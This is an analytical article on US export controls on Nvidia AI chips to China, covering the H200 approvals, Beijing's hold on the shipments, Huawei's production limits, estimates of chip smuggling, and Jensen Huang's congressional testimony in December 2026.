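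Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then held back most of the chips. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

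UDN reports that Chinese officials had privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, reportedly described large AI companies that refused Chinese chips as traitors. He and other senior officials had taken offence when Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep it dependent on American technology.

The chips in Hong Kong amount to about 600,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total 2025 output. Beijing was therefore willing to give up a lot of computing power to preserve demand for Chinese chips. This weakens Huang's argument, because Huawei's home market stayed protected even when Washington allowed sales. Nvidia's defenders can reply that years of American restrictions convinced Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. If so, approving one older chip wasn't enough to change its mind.

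### The case for keeping the controls

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made the most detailed case against the sale in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published shortly before the approval. ("Hopper" is Nvidia's name for the generation that includes the H100 and H200.) The paper argues that Chinese factories can't meet demand, so any chip America sells adds to China's computing power without replacing a Chinese one. The H200 has about 32% more arithmetic power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the 910C, and Huawei's published plans had no chip to match it until the end of 2027.

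The institute estimated that without sales or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would cut that to 1.2 to 6.7 times. The range is wide because the American advantage depends on how many chips China would buy and on whether American companies can use 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips support and the H200 doesn't.

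Events in 2026 support the claim that H200 sales would add to China's supply in the short run. Huawei raised its prices, and some customers who ordered 950DTs won't receive them until the second half of 2027. If one of those customers had bought H200s, Huawei would have sold those Ascends to the next customer in line. But the institute overestimated demand for H200s. It expected Chinese companies to buy them in large numbers because Beijing had no restrictions on them at the time.

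Three researchers discussed the dispute with The Wire China. McGuire said that Huawei's chips are "nowhere near as good" as Nvidia's and that Huawei can't make nearly enough of them. He thinks Nvidia owes much of its lead to limits on selling chipmaking machines to China. Gregory Allen, an export control expert who also supports controls, accused Nvidia of trying to scare policymakers with numbers that ignore quality. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, compared Huawei's stockpile with American production, which he puts at the equivalent of more than 60 million 910Cs over 2025 and 2026.

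Heim's comparison understates the gap, because the stockpile almost certainly consisted of dies, not finished chips. It was enough for at most 1.5 million 910Cs, or 2.5% of his American total. The Wire China also cites Epoch AI's finding that Huawei made 6% of the AI chips sold worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, or about 3% after adjusting for performance.

### What the TSMC dies show

Nvidia cited the stockpile as a sign of Huawei's strength. Heim draws the opposite conclusion, asking why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could make that many chips in China. That is a good question, but a company may buy abroad because it's cheaper or quicker, or because its domestic supplier is busy making phone processors. The key question is how many accelerators Huawei could have made without TSMC.

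How much Huawei needed TSMC's dies in 2025 depends on SMIC's output. On JP Morgan's forecast for SMIC, Huawei could have built at most about 245,000 910Cs from Chinese dies alone, less than a third of the accelerators SemiAnalysis expected it to ship. On SemiAnalysis's much higher forecast for SMIC, Huawei could have built about 940,000, and memory would have limited production with or without TSMC's dies.

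In the first case, the proxy orders more than tripled Huawei's output. American controls had failed to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei, but Huawei needed TSMC because the controls on machines had kept SMIC small. In the second case, the proxy orders contributed much less to that year's sales, and SMIC had expanded despite the controls. The low yield that Cambricon reportedly gets from SMIC makes the first case more likely.

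A large output of chips built on diverted dies can be evidence both that dies got past export controls and that China needed them. It isn't evidence that controls on chipmaking machines failed. Output from 2026 onwards is a better test of those controls, because Huawei can't put the old TSMC dies into the 950. If Huawei ships close to 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 and teardowns find SMIC dies in the 950s, it will have become much less dependent on foreign foundries. It would still depend on foreign memory. By Epoch AI's figures, chips with foreign memory provide 44% of Huawei's 2026 computing power.

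### Whether smuggling makes controls pointless

Some opponents argue that hardware controls can't work because smugglers will get around them. This argument was easiest to believe in 2024, when reporters found dozens of Chinese sellers openly offering restricted Nvidia chips and American prosecutors had brought few cases.

Later evidence confirms that the leak was large. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 480,000 smuggled H100e, three times its estimate for 2024. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, researchers have also found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on Blackwells, which Nvidia has never been allowed to sell to China. Such patterns may identify the type of chip but not its location, so models trained on Blackwells rented in Malaysia could show the same patterns as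 models trained on smuggled ones.

Smuggling looks more serious when compared with Huawei's production than with Nvidia's. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling in 2025 is close to Huawei's total production that year but only 4% of Nvidia's. The next table shows estimates of how smuggling and H200 sales would change the balance in 2026. They assume that smuggling continues at the 2025 rate and count the H200s in Hong Kong as part of Nvidia's 2026 output.

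| Chinese side includes | Chinese side | Rest of Nvidia's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output | 880,000 H100e | 23.0 million H100e | 26 to 1 |
| Smuggled chips as well | 1.36 million | 22.5 million | 17 to 1 |
| The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong as well | 1.96 million | 21.9 million | 11 to 1 |

The ratios in the table show that smuggling on this scale narrows the gap without closing it. They don't compare China with the United States, because the table leaves out rented chips and every designer except Huawei and Nvidia, and Nvidia sells to the whole world. At the markups Epoch AI reports for smuggled chips, Chinese buyers get between half and two thirds as many chips for their money as they would at the manufacturer's price.

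Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the November 2026 rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. Tencent has an interest in opposing the rule, and Lau was talking about renting chips, not smuggling them. Still, his remark suggests that the controls hurt Chinese companies, because if they could easily replace rented chips with smuggled ones, losing the rented ones would hardly matter.

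The evidence therefore supports the criticism that the rules on finished chips relied on sellers knowing their customers and on inspections that came too late, but not the broader claim that controls can't work.

### The view from China

Chinese officials present the controls as harmful to everyone and helpful to China's own industry in the long run. Global Times reports that the Commerce Ministry said on 17 November 2026 that the remote-access rule disrupted global supply chains. The newspaper also quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, as saying that a long halt to H200 shipments could speed up the move to Chinese chips. Another analyst, Chen Jing, said Ascend and Cambricon processors can already handle many of the tasks involved in running finished models. Although these comments appeared in a state newspaper, they are consistent with Huang's warning about Huawei.

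In the same article, telecoms expert Xiang Ligang named the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck and expected the gap between the best American and Chinese models to last for some time. UDN reports analysts' estimates that China would need at least ten years to catch up with today's extreme ultraviolet machines, and up to 50 in the most pessimistic view.

According to UDN, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that Chinese AI chips were only two years behind American ones. He said that their hardware and software were fine and that the only problem was that factories couldn't make enough of them. He expected the shortage to be the main constraint from 2026 to 2028 and to ease considerably in about five years.

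His confidence in the software is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's failure to complete a training run on Ascends. He also has a reason to call the shortage temporary, since investors like to hear that. His remark about capacity is more credible, because he has little reason to exaggerate a shortage of chips his own company needs. That remark supports the Institute for Progress's position on the next few years, when American sales would mostly add to China's supply. If he is also right about the 2030s, Huang's argument would be stronger then, because Huawei could make enough chips to compete for customers abroad.

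### What low output argues for

Supporters of controls often treat low Chinese output as a reason not to sell. Lutnick's argument about dependence relies on the same fact, because a country that can't make enough chips has more reason to keep buying American ones. The two sides disagree because they have different aims. If the aim is to limit China's computing power over the next two or three years, scarcity makes every sale more valuable to China and therefore more harmful to the United States. Scarcity also creates an opening to keep Chinese companies using Nvidia's software, but only if Beijing lets the chips in, which it mostly didn't in 2026.

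Even high output by Huawei would not settle the dispute over export controls. Nvidia argued that withholding its chips from China was pointless because Huawei was strong. But if Huawei could supply the world, Chinese companies would have less need for H200s, and selling them H200s would do less to keep them dependent on American chips.

The effect of tighter limits on machines and memory depends on which part is scarcest. Huawei can't build more 950DTs without more HBM, so reducing SMIC's output of logic dies would have little immediate effect on that chip. The 950PR probably uses a more plentiful kind of memory, so its production is more likely to depend on SMIC. Smuggled memory accounts for only about 40,000 of the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates for 2026, and Huawei's older stock is already in China, where export controls can't reach it. New limits on memory would therefore work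 mainly by restricting the machines that CXMT uses to make HBM. SemiAnalysis expects the number of wafers CXMT uses for HBM to more than triple between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, so the effect would come mostly in those two years.

Tighter limits risk giving China more reason to develop its own machines, though they would probably add less to that incentive than the first restrictions did. The incentive already seems strong, since Huawei set up the toolmaker SiCarrier before any such tightening and the Chinese government already plans an enormous expansion of advanced capacity.

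### The hearings of December 2026

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November 2026, and in the first week of December he answered questions from both houses of Congress. The day before his first appearance, Nvidia softened its position on exports, having urged the government a year earlier to let it sell more. WOKV's *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance* quotes the company as confident that Congress and the administration could decide "which chips can be exported to countries of concern and in what quantities".

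On 1 December Huang met members of two House committees behind closed doors. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Republican majority's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he no longer denied that chip smuggling had happened and called it a "complex problem". He wouldn't say whether he stood by his 2025 statement that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and he couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed.

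Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified the next day. Lawmakers said afterwards that he had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia's controls had probably been those of a company that makes video game chips.

Huang publicly acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a supply chain too complicated for Nvidia to follow. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying the leak was "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia had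 found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after the company blocked some inspections.

Huang's testimony confirms that smuggling happened but does not narrow the range of estimates, because he gave no figure. In his written statement to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked for a partnership between industry and government. He left out the warning about Huawei that he had given the House two days earlier.

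Nvidia's new tracking requirement may eventually produce better data. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that some overseas cloud companies will have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that checks which chips a customer has and where they are. It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, or about 2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Smugglers are unlikely to leave it running, but a list of chips that have stopped sending data would at least show investigators where to look.

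Congress is considering two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, that would add controls on chip exports. According to Global Times, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

The Senate Banking Committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't attend a hearing on 17 December, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. Lutnick has said he will attend. He gave Congress the 200,000 estimate in June 2025, and his department approved the H200 sales seven months later. Senators could therefore ask him what that figure counted and whether the department still believed it when it changed the policy.
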